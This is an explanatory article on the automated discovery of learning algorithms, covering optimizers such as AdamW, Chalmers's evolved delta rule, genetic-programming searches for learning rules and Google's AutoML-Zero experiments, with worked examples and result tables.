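# Automated Discovery of Learning Algorithms by Program Search and Meta-Learning

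## What does it mean for a machine to discover a learning algorithm?

The automated discovery of learning algorithms is a branch of machine learning research in which a computer searches for the rules that other programs use to learn from data. A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes a system's parameters in response to data so that the system performs better. In an artificial neural network, the parameters are the strengths, or weights, of the connections between simple units. People designed almost all the learning algorithms in common use, partly through mathematics and partly through trial and error. Since the late 1980s, a few researchers have tried to automate the trial and error.

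In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) calls the subject metalearning, or learning to learn, and dates his first publication on it to 1987. The earliest experiments used networks of a few units. Later, in *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) had a computer assemble complete learning algorithms from school mathematics. A search at Google produced Lion, which *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats as one of five representative methods for training neural networks, alongside four designed by people. Many of these rules fit on a few lines. A recurring question is how hard short rules are to find, and the answer depends a good deal on how much help people build into a search before it starts.

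### Gradient descent, momentum and AdamW

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function sums up the network's errors on some examples in a single number, and lower is better. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each parameter. Each entry is a slope: how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction. With $\theta_t$ for the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the rule is

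$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, a parameter at 2.0 with a slope of 0.5 moves to 1.95. The computer then recalculates the gradient there and repeats the step, often many thousands of times. Because computing the gradient over a whole data set takes a lot of computation, practitioners estimate it from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average but noisy for any single batch. Deng and colleagues trace the theory of this method, called stochastic gradient descent, to work by Robbins and Monro in 1951.

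Momentum, which the same survey credits to Polyak in 1964, gives the parameters something like inertia. The computer keeps a running velocity $u$ for each parameter and adds the newest gradient step to it:

$$u_{t+1} = \beta u_t - \eta\, g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_{t+1}$$

The constant $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is often set to 0.9. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the velocity builds up to $1/(1-\beta)$ times the plain step, or ten times at $\beta = 0.9$. The contributions largely cancel when noise flips the gradient's sign from batch to batch. Momentum requires storing one more number per parameter and tends to overshoot in narrow valleys of the loss.

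Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a second running average. Their method tracks the mean of recent gradients, $m$, and the mean of their squares, $v$. At every step each mean moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the newest value:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the first steps. Dividing $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$ corrects this and gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. Each parameter then moves by $\eta\, \hat m_t / (\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ evens out the scale, so a parameter whose gradients are always a hundred times larger than another's still takes steps of about the same size.

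AdamW differs from Adam in the treatment of one term. Practitioners often want weights to shrink slightly at every step, a habit known as weight decay, which tends to help a network on new data. The common software libraries did this by adding a multiple of each weight to its gradient. In plain gradient descent that works. In Adam the added term passes through the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with everything else, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the term out of the division. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints, with a typical decay constant of $\lambda = 0.1$ for language models, the result is

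$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} - \eta \lambda\, \theta_t$$

On image classification, Loshchilov and Hutter measured a 15% relative improvement in test error over Adam with the older treatment. They take direct weight decay from a description that Hanson and Pratt gave in 1988. So for about three years, a useful rule of a few lines, made of older parts, was one small edit away from a popular one. This is weak evidence about how hard the rule was to find, because nobody recorded how many people were looking or what else they tried, whereas a machine search at least leaves a record of its attempts.

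The update rule is the part of a learning algorithm that computes each parameter change. Gradient descent, momentum and AdamW are update rules of the kind called optimizers, which turn gradients into parameter changes but do not compute the gradients themselves. In a network with several layers, backpropagation computes the gradients by carrying the error at the output backwards through the layers to find the slope for every weight. A search for a better optimizer is usually given backpropagation, which leaves it much less to discover.

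### The inner and the outer loop

Nobody can tell how well an update rule will train a network just by reading it, so a search has to test each candidate rule by using it. The search runs two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model with a candidate rule and measures how well the training went. The outer loop uses these measurements to improve the rule by dropping bad candidates, altering good ones and sending the altered versions back to the inner loop. The set of candidates that a search can express is its search space.

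This arrangement takes a lot of computation, because each step of the outer loop requires at least one complete training run. Researchers usually respond with proxy tasks, which are small problems that need less computation and stand in for the ones they care about. The scores are also noisy. In *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks*, a review of the field's first decade, Yao (1999) notes that the same rule scores differently with different random starting weights, and recommends averaging over several starts. He adds that a rule evolved on one network design will suit that design, so finding a general rule requires varying the designs and the tasks during the search.

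The outer loop can be an evolutionary algorithm, blind sampling or even gradient descent. Not every outer loop discovers a learning algorithm in an interesting sense. Several groups in the 1980s and 1990s used evolution to set the learning rate and momentum of backpropagation, and Yao judges that such work "hardly touches the fundamental part of a training algorithm", which for him is the update rule itself. But there is no sharp border between tuning constants and discovering a rule, because a formula with enough adjustable constants can express quite different rules as the constants change.

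Biologists use a similar picture. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe natural selection as an optimization over generations that shapes a brain, which then learns within its lifetime.

### An experiment from 1990

In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) ran both loops on a problem small enough to follow by hand. He wanted to see whether a population of systems that could not learn would evolve the ability to learn.

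His networks had one layer: a few input units, each with a direct connection to an output unit. He assumed that the change in a connection's weight should depend only on information available at that connection, and that every connection should follow the same formula. For the connection from input $j$ to output $i$ this leaves four quantities: the activation of the input $a_j$, the activation of the output $o_i$, the correct answer $t_i$ (the letter stands here for the training signal and no longer for time) and the present weight $w_{ij}$. The formula adds up these four and their six pairwise products, each with its own coefficient:

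$$\Delta w_{ij} = k_0\,(k_1 w_{ij} + k_2 a_j + k_3 o_i + k_4 t_i + k_5 w_{ij} a_j + k_6 w_{ij} o_i + k_7 w_{ij} t_i + k_8 a_j o_i + k_9 a_j t_i + k_{10} o_i t_i)$$

A string of 35 bits, the genome, fixes all eleven numbers. The first five bits encode the overall scale $k_0$, one bit for the sign and four for a size of zero or a power of two from 1/256 to 64. Each of the other ten coefficients gets three bits, one for the sign and two for a size of 0, 1, 2 or 4. Chalmers gives this genome as an example:

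`11011 000 000 000 000 000 000 000 010 110 000`

It decodes to $k_0 = 4$, $k_8 = -2$ and $k_9 = 2$, with zeros everywhere else. Put into the formula, that makes

$$\Delta w_{ij} = 4\,(-2 a_j o_i + 2 a_j t_i) = 8\, a_j (t_i - o_i)$$

This is the delta rule, also known as the Widrow-Hoff rule, which people had long used to train single-layer networks. It changes a weight in proportion to the output error, and only if the input was active. Suppose the right answer is 1 and the network outputs 0.25. The weight from an active input ($a_j = 1$) increases by $8 \times 0.75 = 6$, and the weight from an inactive input doesn't change.

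The delta rule is gradient descent for this kind of network. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(t_i - o_i)^2$, the gradient for weight $w_{ij}$ is $-a_j(t_i - o_i)$, so a step against the gradient is a positive multiple of $a_j(t_i - o_i)$. The output units in the experiment passed the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. For those units, the same formula follows from cross-entropy, another standard loss. Neither the genome nor the scoring refers to gradients, so a search that finds the delta rule has found gradient descent without being given the idea of a gradient.

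For the inner loop, Chalmers prepared a pool of 30 tasks. In each task, a network with two to seven inputs had to learn which input patterns call for a 1 and which for a 0. One task was to report whether the fifth input was on, another to recognise a single pattern. All 30 were linearly separable, meaning that a single weighted sum with a threshold can classify every pattern correctly. Each evolutionary run used 20 tasks drawn at random. For each task, the program set up a network with random weights between –1 and 1, went through the training examples ten times while the candidate rule changed the weights, and measured the remaining error. The average error over the 20 tasks determined the rule's fitness, on a scale from 0 to 100% where 50% is chance. In ten passes, even a well-chosen delta rule reaches only about 98%.

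The outer loop was a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding. It began with 40 random bit strings. In each generation, the program scored every string and copied it into the next population with a probability proportional to its fitness. The program swapped stretches of bits between pairs in four-fifths of the population and left the rest intact. It then flipped each bit with a 1% probability, but always kept the best string from the previous generation. A run usually lasted 1,000 generations.

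At the start no rule scored outside the band from 40% to 60%, which means that nothing was learning. After 1,000 generations the best rule in the population typically scored between 80% and 98%. Chalmers lists the winners of ten runs, and several reduce to a short formula:

| Best rule at the end of the run | Fitness |
|---|---|
| $4\,a_j(t_i - o_i)$, the delta rule | 98.0% |
| $a_j(t_i - o_i)$, the delta rule with a smaller learning rate | 89.6% |
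| $8\,(a_j - 0.5)(t_i - o_i)$ | 98.3% |
| $4\,(a_j - 0.25)(t_i - o_i)$ | 97.6% |
| six other rules | 79.2% to 94.3% |

He estimated that the delta rule appeared in "perhaps 20%" of a larger number of runs with similar settings. Constants can also matter a lot. The first two rows of the table have the same formula, but the rule with a learning rate four times smaller scores more than eight points lower because it is still learning after ten passes.

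Researchers now use the term meta-generalization for how well a discovered rule performs on tasks, models and training lengths absent from its search. Chalmers had held out ten of his 30 tasks to measure this. When the rules evolved on the other 20, the winners averaged 92.3% on those tasks and 91.9% on the ten new ones. When the rules evolved on a single task, the winners averaged 89.7% on that task and 53% on the new ones, barely above chance. Scores on new tasks rose as he added tasks to the evolutionary environment, but stayed well below scores on the old ones until it held about ten, where the gap almost closed.

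The rules found using only one task were not general learning algorithms. A formula can push the weights towards the one configuration that its only task requires, and Chalmers compares such a rule to the development of an innate ability. General learning became an advantage only when the environment was too varied for this to work. The result remains a good warning to later searches, but the test was mild because the new tasks came from the same pool as the old ones, and the networks still had a single layer and trained for ten passes.

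### How much of the delta rule was already in the code?

Chalmers deliberately chose the formula so that it could express the delta rule. He writes that one might well accuse him of using prior knowledge to constrain the search, but argues that a rule this simple can be included in the search space without much rigging.

His coding is simple enough for us to quantify the help. A genome encodes the delta rule, at some positive learning rate, if eight of the ten coefficients are zero and the other two, on $a_j o_i$ and $a_j t_i$, are equal in size and opposite in sign, with $k_0$ making the product positive. Since zero has two encodings (its sign bit does nothing), 23,040 of the $2^{35}$ possible strings qualify, or about one in 1.5 million. A run evaluates at most 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 strings. A program that drew 40,000 strings at random would therefore find a version of the delta rule in a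 little under 3% of its runs, compared with perhaps 20% for the genetic algorithm. The 3% figure overstates how often random drawing would find a useful rule, because many of the qualifying strings have a learning rate far too small or too large to be useful.

On this estimate, selection and recombination improved the odds by a factor of about seven, perhaps somewhat more. That gain is modest next to what the formula contributed. Before the first generation ran, the design had narrowed the search from every conceivable way of changing a weight to a family in which one member in 1.5 million was the textbook answer.

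The narrowing also excluded some learning rules. Yao notes that no rule with products of three or four quantities could appear. Backpropagation was out of reach too, and Chalmers describes a dilemma for anyone trying to evolve it this way: the genetic code would have to be either highly complex, or simple but rigged in advance to contain it.

### Rules as programs and rules as weights

Samy Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier began much as Chalmers did, with a formula whose form was fixed. *Learning a synaptic learning rule* (1991) treated the rule for changing a connection as a function with adjustable parameters, which an optimization method set. The function was the same in many neurons and used only local information. *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (1994) let the formula itself vary. Genetic programming stores each formula as a tree of operations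 and exchanges branches between good trees, so the number of terms and the shape of the rule can change along with the constants. Bengio and colleagues report that it found better rules than their earlier methods, and that the best one outperformed backpropagation on a given set of tasks. A bibliographer's note describes that rule as similar to backpropagation with its differential cubed.

The earlier search had less freedom than it seems, because its ingredients were exactly those of backpropagation. Radi and Poli list them in *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks* as the activation of the input neuron, the error of the output neuron and the derivative of the output neuron's activation function, together with algebraic operators. They also object that the new rule was tested only on a very specific problem. Their own search used a somewhat wider set of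 ingredients and networks whose units switch abruptly between 0 and 1, which backpropagation cannot train. One run took about ten days of processor time and produced several rules. Radi and Poli could see by reading the rules that each contained the delta rule in the part for the output layer. They left open whether the rules were general.

In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) argues that no small set of fixed algorithms captures learning, and that a system should both solve each problem and improve the strategies it uses for solving problems. He later explained that the thesis applied genetic programming to itself, so that programs would evolve better ways of evolving programs, with further levels stacked above. According to the abstract, the few empirical results show no concrete case of self-reference, and the computers of the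 day were clearly too weak to make one likely. The thesis proposed a research programme but did not contain a discovered learning algorithm.

In Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, the procedure for changing weights is itself a neural network, with feedback connections that let it inspect and alter its own weights while it runs. Gradient descent sets the starting weights, and from then on the network's own activity determines how they change. The learning rule exists only as the joint effect of many trained connections, not as written instructions.

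Real and colleagues base their account of the field on the difference between numerical discovery, which produces a set of coefficients or a neural network, and symbolic discovery, which produces an equation or a computer program. They argue that people can more easily interpret symbolic results or transfer them elsewhere. They class Chalmers's rules as numerical and the Montreal group's 1994 rule as an early symbolic one. By that standard, the delta rule in the 1990 experiment is a list of numbers, although the list is short enough that anyone can turn it into a formula. The distinction therefore depends largely on size, since people can read eleven small coefficients at a glance but not ten thousand trained weights.

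Readable programs and learned optimizers call for different outer loops. Program search edits programs and selects among them, and it moves in discrete steps because half an instruction has no meaning. A learned optimizer's update rule is a neural network whose weights can all be changed slightly, so the outer loop can adjust it gradually, a process known as meta-training. A learned optimizer also takes far more bits to store. A modest network with 10,000 weights at 32 bits each takes 320,000 bits before compression, while Chalmers's genome takes 35.

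### What counts as short

A rule's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given language. A fair coin produces one particular string of $n$ bits with probability $1/2^n$, so each extra bit halves the chance of finding a rule by random guessing. The delta rule takes 35 bits to write in Chalmers's code, but 23,040 different strings encode it, so finding one of them at random is only as hard as guessing about 20.5 bits.

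The phrase "in a stated language" matters because an algorithm's length depends heavily on what the language already provides. Twenty bits suffice because the code supplies the four local quantities, their products, the sum and the instruction to treat all connections alike, none of which the genome has to specify. Similarly, a programmer can choose AdamW in a single line because TensorFlow and PyTorch include it, as Loshchilov and Hutter mention. That line calls library code for the moving averages and corrections, which relies on a much larger body of code to compute gradients. AdamW is about as short as a program can be when measured in library calls, but much longer when measured in additions and multiplications, including those for backpropagation.

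A theorem in algorithmic information theory limits how much a program's length depends on the language it is written in. With a fixed translator, any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in any other, so the length of the shortest program for a task differs between two languages by at most the length of the translator. That difference hardly matters for a program of a million bits. But the translator may be many times longer than a rule of 20 or 50 bits, so the choice of language can determine whether such a rule counts as short.

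The choice of search space affects how hard it is to find a good algorithm. Real and colleagues observe that researchers usually build search spaces from sophisticated components designed by experts. These spaces are dense with good solutions, and in some of them random sampling does almost as well as advanced methods. Their own space offers only operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and it deliberately excludes derivatives. They report that acceptable algorithms in this space can be as rare as one in $10^{12}$ (about $2^{40}$), even for a trivial task. A language that could express every kind of learning behaviour would be even harder to search, and Yao dismisses doing so as clearly impractical.

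So it is meaningless to say that a short learning rule is easy or hard to find without specifying the language. Given a language, one can measure the density of acceptable algorithms, which is the share of randomly drawn candidates that match or beat a chosen reference. This density is unknown even for Chalmers's space, because he had no reason to count the many strings that differ from the delta rule but score as well. One can also count how many candidates a search tried and how much computation each trial used, but one has to know where the search began too. Chalmers's populations started from random strings, whereas a search with a warm start begins from an algorithm that already works and doesn't have to find the bits that specify it.

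## Can evolution assemble a whole learning algorithm from basic arithmetic?

Chalmers, and later Bengio and colleagues, searched only for an update rule and supplied the rest, including the network. Real and colleagues supplied much less in AutoML-Zero. Their main search starts with empty programs and has to find the model, its starting weights, how it predicts and how it learns together.

### Setup, Predict and Learn

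Every candidate consists of three lists of instructions, called Setup, Predict and Learn. Code that the search cannot alter runs them on a task. It sets all memory to zero, runs Setup once, and then goes through the training examples one at a time. For each example, it places the features (the numbers that describe the input) in memory, runs Predict, and reads the prediction from a fixed address. It places the correct label in memory only after reading the prediction, and then runs Learn. After training, it runs Predict, but not Learn, on new validation examples. The score for a task is the average error on these examples, and the candidate's score is the median over several tasks.

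The memory has separate numbered addresses for scalars (single numbers), vectors and square matrices. The number of features in the task sets the size of the vectors and matrices, so with 16 features, every vector has 16 entries and every matrix is 16 by 16. The contents persist from one call to the next, so Setup can write starting weights into a matrix, Predict can use them and Learn can change them. But no address is reserved for weights, and a program may have none. Each instruction specifies an operation, the addresses of its inputs and the address for its result, for instance "multiply vector 3 by scalar 2 and write the result to vector 5". Some instructions also contain constants, which the search must also find.

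Real and colleagues provide 65 school-level operations, one of which does nothing. The list has arithmetic, trigonometry, exponentials and logarithms, vectors and matrices, means and standard deviations, and random numbers, but no derivatives.

The list still suits neural networks rather well. One instruction multiplies a matrix by a vector, which is most of the computation in a network layer. Another takes the larger of two vectors entry by entry. If one of the two is zero, this is the ReLU, a very common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list also includes the derivative of the ReLU, the Heaviside step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Another instruction computes the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another. The gradient for a layer's weight matrix has this form.

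In classification tasks, the fixed code also helps by passing each prediction through a sigmoid before Learn runs. For the same reason as in Chalmers's experiment, label minus prediction is then the downhill direction of the cross-entropy loss at the output, so a program can compute the first step of gradient descent with a single subtraction.

### How the search edits and scores programs

The outer loop uses regularized evolution, which keeps a population of typically 100 to 1,000 programs. In each cycle, it draws ten programs at random and adds a mutated copy of the best one to the population. It then deletes the oldest program, whatever its score. Even the best program is therefore eventually deleted, and only its descendants can remain in the population.

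A mutation does one of three things, with equal probability: it inserts or removes an instruction, replaces all the instructions in one of the three functions with random ones, or changes one argument of an instruction, such as an address or a constant. Removal is twice as likely as insertion, which keeps programs from growing needlessly. Mutating a constant multiplies it by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 and flips its sign 10% of the time.

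Most mutations are harmful or have no effect, so the method only works if it can try a great many. Real and colleagues got each processor core to evaluate between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second, partly by using tiny proxy tasks. Duplicate detection made the search about four times faster. Many mutations don't change a program's behaviour, for example when a new instruction writes to an address that no other instruction reads. So before a full evaluation, the search trains a candidate for ten steps, validates it on ten examples and condenses the 20 predictions into one number, a fingerprint. If that fingerprint matches one of the 100,000 in its store, the search reuses the old score. It still keeps the duplicate in the population, because two programs that behave alike now may behave differently after the next mutation.

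Hurdles gave another factor of five by stopping the training of candidates whose accuracy fell below the 75th percentile of the distinct scores in the current population. The search also stops programs that produce invalid numbers or take more than four times as long as a plain neural network. The time limit excludes slow algorithms even if they are accurate.

The search runs on many cores at once, each evolving its own population. Every so often, each core sends 50 programs to a central server and gets back 50 drawn at random from all the other cores, an exchange known as migration.

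Real and colleagues measured the effect of each addition by repeating a simplified search 30 to 100 times per setting, with only the operations that a simple network needs. The table gives the share of runs that produced something more accurate than a plain neural network trained by gradient descent:

| Search method | 10 processes | 100 processes | 1,000 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized evolution alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
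| with migration | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| and duplicate detection | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| and handwritten digits as tasks for half the processes | 0% | 2% | 27% |
| and hurdles | 0% | 10% | 53% |

With ten processes, even the full method never succeeded, so anyone who tried the idea only at that scale would have concluded that it doesn't work.

### How rare are programs that learn?

Real and colleagues gauged the difficulty of the search by measuring how rare acceptable algorithms are in the search space. They generated simple regression tasks in which the label is a weighted sum of eight random features, $u \cdot x$, with a different random $u$ for each task. A program had 1,000 training examples from which to work out the weights and was acceptable if its error was lower than that of a linear model trained by gradient descent. About one in $10^7$ randomly generated programs met this standard.

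They did the same for three variants, which differed in whether the label included a constant offset and whether the search had to find the whole program or only the Learn function. The figure of one in $10^{12}$ given above comes from the harder cases they measured. A core that tests 10,000 programs per second needs about three years to test $10^{12}$ programs.

Real and colleagues measured these densities in a much smaller space than the one described above. They allowed only the operations that the known solution requires and fixed each function at its length in that solution. For linear regression, Learn had exactly four instructions because gradient descent needs four: subtract the prediction from the label, multiply by the learning rate, multiply by the features, and add the result to the weights. They write that random search would have found no solutions without these restrictions.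 The density in the full space, with all 65 operations and programs of any length, is almost certainly far lower, but random sampling is too slow to measure it.

Evolution was about five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, a small advantage close to the factor of seven estimated above for Chalmers's genetic algorithm. Each evolutionary run tested only 10,000 programs, so on these figures roughly one run in 200 succeeded. The comparison somewhat understates evolution's efficiency, because Real and colleagues counted at most one success per run to avoid counting copies. The advantage grew as the tasks got harder, and their blog post on the work put it at up to tens of thousands of times.

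The advantage of evolution over blind sampling should grow with the number of instructions a task needs. Suppose a task needs four particular instructions, and a random instruction has a 1 in 50 chance of being the right one. Blind sampling needs about $50^4$, or 6.25 million, attempts to get all four. If each correct instruction improved the score by itself, a search that kept its gains would need only about 4 × 50 = 200. With eight instructions, blind sampling needs about 39 trillion attempts, and the search that keeps its gains needs about 400. Real searches fall between these extremes because only some partial solutions improve the score.

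Linear regression has such a partial solution: a program that omits the subtraction and adds a small multiple of the label times the features to its weights. For features of this kind, the average of $(u \cdot x)\,x$ is $u$, so the weights drift in the right direction, although they never stop growing. The program predicts better than one that learns nothing, and adding one instruction can turn it into gradient descent. Real and colleagues call such intermediate discoveries stepping stones and credit them with evolution's advantage over random search. The advantage therefore depends on the task as well as the search method, since a task that rewards only the finished algorithm gives evolution no partial solutions to select.

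### How the search found backpropagation

The next test used labels from a small neural network, the teacher, with eight inputs, a hidden layer of eight ReLU units and random weights. Here random search no longer found any solution. Evolution did, and its program appears below in ordinary notation, with $x$ for the features and $y$ for the label:

| Function | Instruction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
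| Setup | $W \leftarrow$ random numbers very close to 0 | weights of the first layer |
| | $\eta \leftarrow 4.1$ | learning rate |
| | $q \leftarrow$ random numbers around –0.03 | weights of the second layer |
| Predict | $h = Wx$ | inputs to the hidden units |
| | $r = \max(0, h)$ | ReLU |
| | $p = q \cdot r$ | prediction |
| Learn | $k =$ Heaviside$(h)$ | 1 for active hidden units, 0 for the rest |
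| | $e = y - p$ | error |
| | $s = \eta e$ | error times learning rate |
| | $d = s\,k$ | change for the second layer |
| | $b = d \odot q$ (entry by entry) | error carried back to the hidden units |
| | $G = b\,x^\top$ | change for the first layer |
| | $W \leftarrow W + G$ | update of the first layer |
| | $q \leftarrow q + d$ | update of the second layer |

The line that computes $b$ is the central step of backpropagation. A first-layer weight's effect on the error depends on how strongly its hidden unit feeds into the output, which is given by the unit's entry in $q$. The program multiplies the error by $q$, sets the result to zero at inactive units and combines it with the input. For a squared-error loss, this gives exactly the gradient step for $W$.

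The program only approximates gradient descent in the second layer. The correct step for $q$ is $\eta e\, r$, which is proportional to each hidden unit's activity, but the program uses $\eta e\, k$, which treats all active units alike. Take one hidden unit with $h = 3$, a second-layer weight of 0.5, a label of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The prediction is 1.5 and the error is 0.5. The program adds 0.05 to the second-layer weight, where gradient descent would add 0.15. Since active units always have positive values, the shortcut gets the direction right for every weight and only the size wrong. It also saves an instruction. With these operations, exact backpropagation takes nine instructions, the length Real and colleagues had fixed for Learn, and the program they print takes eight.

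The number of tasks determined whether the search found a learning rule. When it scored candidates on a single task, it found a program that used the teacher's prediction function with the teacher's weights hard-coded as constants. When it used 100 tasks, each with its own teacher weights, no fixed set of weights could fit them all, and the search found the backpropagation program. As in Chalmers's experiment, learning gave programs an advantage only when the tasks varied.

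Again the search space was small. Program lengths were fixed, and Setup and Predict could each use only three operations and Learn eight, all taken from a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. There are $8^9$ (about 134 million) ways to fill nine instructions from eight operations, ignoring the addresses. With the 58 operations that Real and colleagues allow in their later searches, there are $58^9$, over 50 million times as many. The result also comes from a single experiment. It is good evidence that selection can put the operations of backpropagation in order once researchers have chosen them.

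### A wider search on small images

For their main experiments, Real and colleagues lifted these restrictions. Setup could use seven operations and up to 21 instructions, Predict 58 operations and up to 21 instructions, and Learn 58 operations and up to 45 instructions. Every program started empty. Each task was to tell apart two of the ten classes of tiny colour images in CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks. The researchers used 36 of the 45 possible pairs for the search and the other nine to choose among its results. To save computation, they multiplied the 3,072 numbers in each image by a random matrix, reducing them to between 8 and 256 features. Half of the 10,000 processes worked on similar tasks with handwritten digits.

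The experiments ran for five days. Real, Liang and colleagues report in *automl zero humies competition entry*, their award submission, that a single experiment evaluated a trillion algorithms.

The earliest useful programs were linear models with constant weights, followed by a rough form of gradient descent. Real and colleagues print one of these rough versions, which starts with small random weights, predicts with a weighted sum of the features, and changes the weights by the features times an error. But it computes the error by dividing the prediction by 1.3 and subtracting the result from the label. When the label and prediction are both 1, the error is still 0.23, so the weights keep changing when they should stop. The program also lacks a learning rate. Further mutations fixed such flaws fairly quickly, and the search then began to add refinements.

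Of 20 experiments, 13 produced a program that beat a two-layer neural network on the nine held-out pairs. Real and colleagues took the best program of all and tested it on full-size images. Because the right constants depend on the number of features, they retuned them first, and they gave two hand-designed rivals as much computation for tuning as the evolved program had used for its discovery and tuning combined. They then tested all three on two-class tasks from other image collections too:

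| Source of the tasks | Best evolved program | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

On CIFAR-10, the evolved algorithm makes about a tenth fewer errors than the network. Results varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points across five random seeds, so the difference is real. Both baselines are weak by the standards of image recognition, though. Good image classifiers of the time relied on convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image, and this search space cannot express it.

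### What the best program does

The winner isn't a two-layer network. It adds a random vector $u$ to the features to get $a = x + u$, subtracts the same vector to get $b = x - u$, and computes its output as

$$o = a^\top W b = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, a_i b_j$$

This is a bilinear form. Each weight multiplies the product of two features, so the program can respond to combinations that a weighted sum of single features misses. There is no hidden layer, so there is no error to backpropagate. The gradient step for $W_{ij}$ is the error times $a_i b_j$, which is the delta rule applied to products of features instead of single features.

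The program then divides this step by the size of the matrix of products. Real and colleagues describe the result as a gradient of unit length. In the code they print, however, the division leaves out the error, so the step's length roughly equals the error. Either way, an image with large feature values doesn't move the weights further than one with small values.

The strangest part of the program is that it predicts with different weights after training. It keeps a running sum of its weight matrices from every step. At the end of Predict it loads this sum as its weights, and at the end of Learn it puts the current weights back. Predict and Learn alternate during training, so the program never predicts with the sum. Learn doesn't run during validation, so from the second example onwards the program predicts with the sum. In a two-class task only the direction of the weights matters, and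 the sum points in the same direction as the average. Averaging the weights smooths out the noise that single examples introduce. Polyak and Juditsky published a version of this technique in 1992.

Real and colleagues tested each feature by deleting it, retuning the constants and measuring the accuracy again. Accuracy fell by 4.11 percentage points without the accumulated weights, 1.46 without the bilinear form, 1.20 without the normalization and 0.16 without the noise. Two other pieces of code that had looked interesting had no effect. All four useful features also improved simpler algorithms when added to them. This makes the 1.84-point margin over the network less impressive, because the network was a plain one and would have scored higher with weight averaging, a technique nearly thirty years old.

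### Three changes of habitat

Real and colleagues next asked whether different tasks lead to different algorithms. This time they used a warm start, beginning every population with the two-layer network from the teacher experiment. They ran each condition and its control 30 times.

In one condition, programs saw only 80 training examples, 100 times each. In 8 of 30 runs, evolution added random noise to the inputs of the hidden units, a known way to keep a network from memorizing its examples. This never happened with 800 examples. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.002 for a difference this large, which is weaker evidence than the published value of 0.0005 but still makes chance an unlikely explanation.

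Another condition shortened the training to ten passes over 800 examples. All 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training lasted ten times as long. A shrinking rate lets a program take large steps early and settle before training ends. One program did this with a single instruction that replaces the learning rate with its arctangent at every step. Starting at 0.37, the rate falls to 0.354, then 0.341. Because $\arctan(z)$ is close to $z - z^3/3$ for small $z$, repeating it makes the rate fall roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 0.014 after the 8,000 steps of training. Over a long run, this curve is much flatter than the nearly exponential one Real and colleagues describe. People also use schedules of this shape, but would not normally write them as a repeated arctangent.

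When the tasks included all ten image classes at once, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weights, but none of the 30 control runs with two classes did. Real and colleagues say they don't know why.

The controls make this the most careful part of the study. They show that the result of a search depends on its tasks in partly predictable ways. But these searches modified a working network rather than discovering one from scratch.

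### What stood in the way

The design of the search space creates several obstacles. Programs process one example at a time, so they cannot express methods that compare the examples in a batch. They also have no loops and cannot call functions of their own, so the search has to discover each layer of a ten-layer network separately, even though all ten do the same thing.

A subtler problem is that many evolved programs compute their learning rate from other quantities, such as the length of a vector that happens to be a good value on the search tasks. On images with many more features, that length changes and the learning rate becomes useless. Ordinary tuning doesn't help because there is no constant to tune. Real and colleagues had to read the code to find such lines and replace them with constants by hand, which restored performance. The search alone therefore didn't ensure meta-generalization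 to larger tasks.

In the same blog post, Real and colleagues concede that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". All the techniques in the best program have published precedents.

### From loss functions to robots

Much of the follow-up work kept the primitive operations but searched for only part of a learning algorithm. *AutoLoss-Zero* (2021) searches only for the loss function. It builds formulas out of operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithm, and uses standard methods for the network and its training. The narrower search lets it work on practical problems such as detecting objects in photographs. *Next Generation Loss Function for Image Classification* (2024), which also evolves loss functions, criticizes AutoML-Zero for a search space and strategies too specialized for wide application. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023)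 extends duplicate detection to other kinds of automated search, such as searches for network designs.

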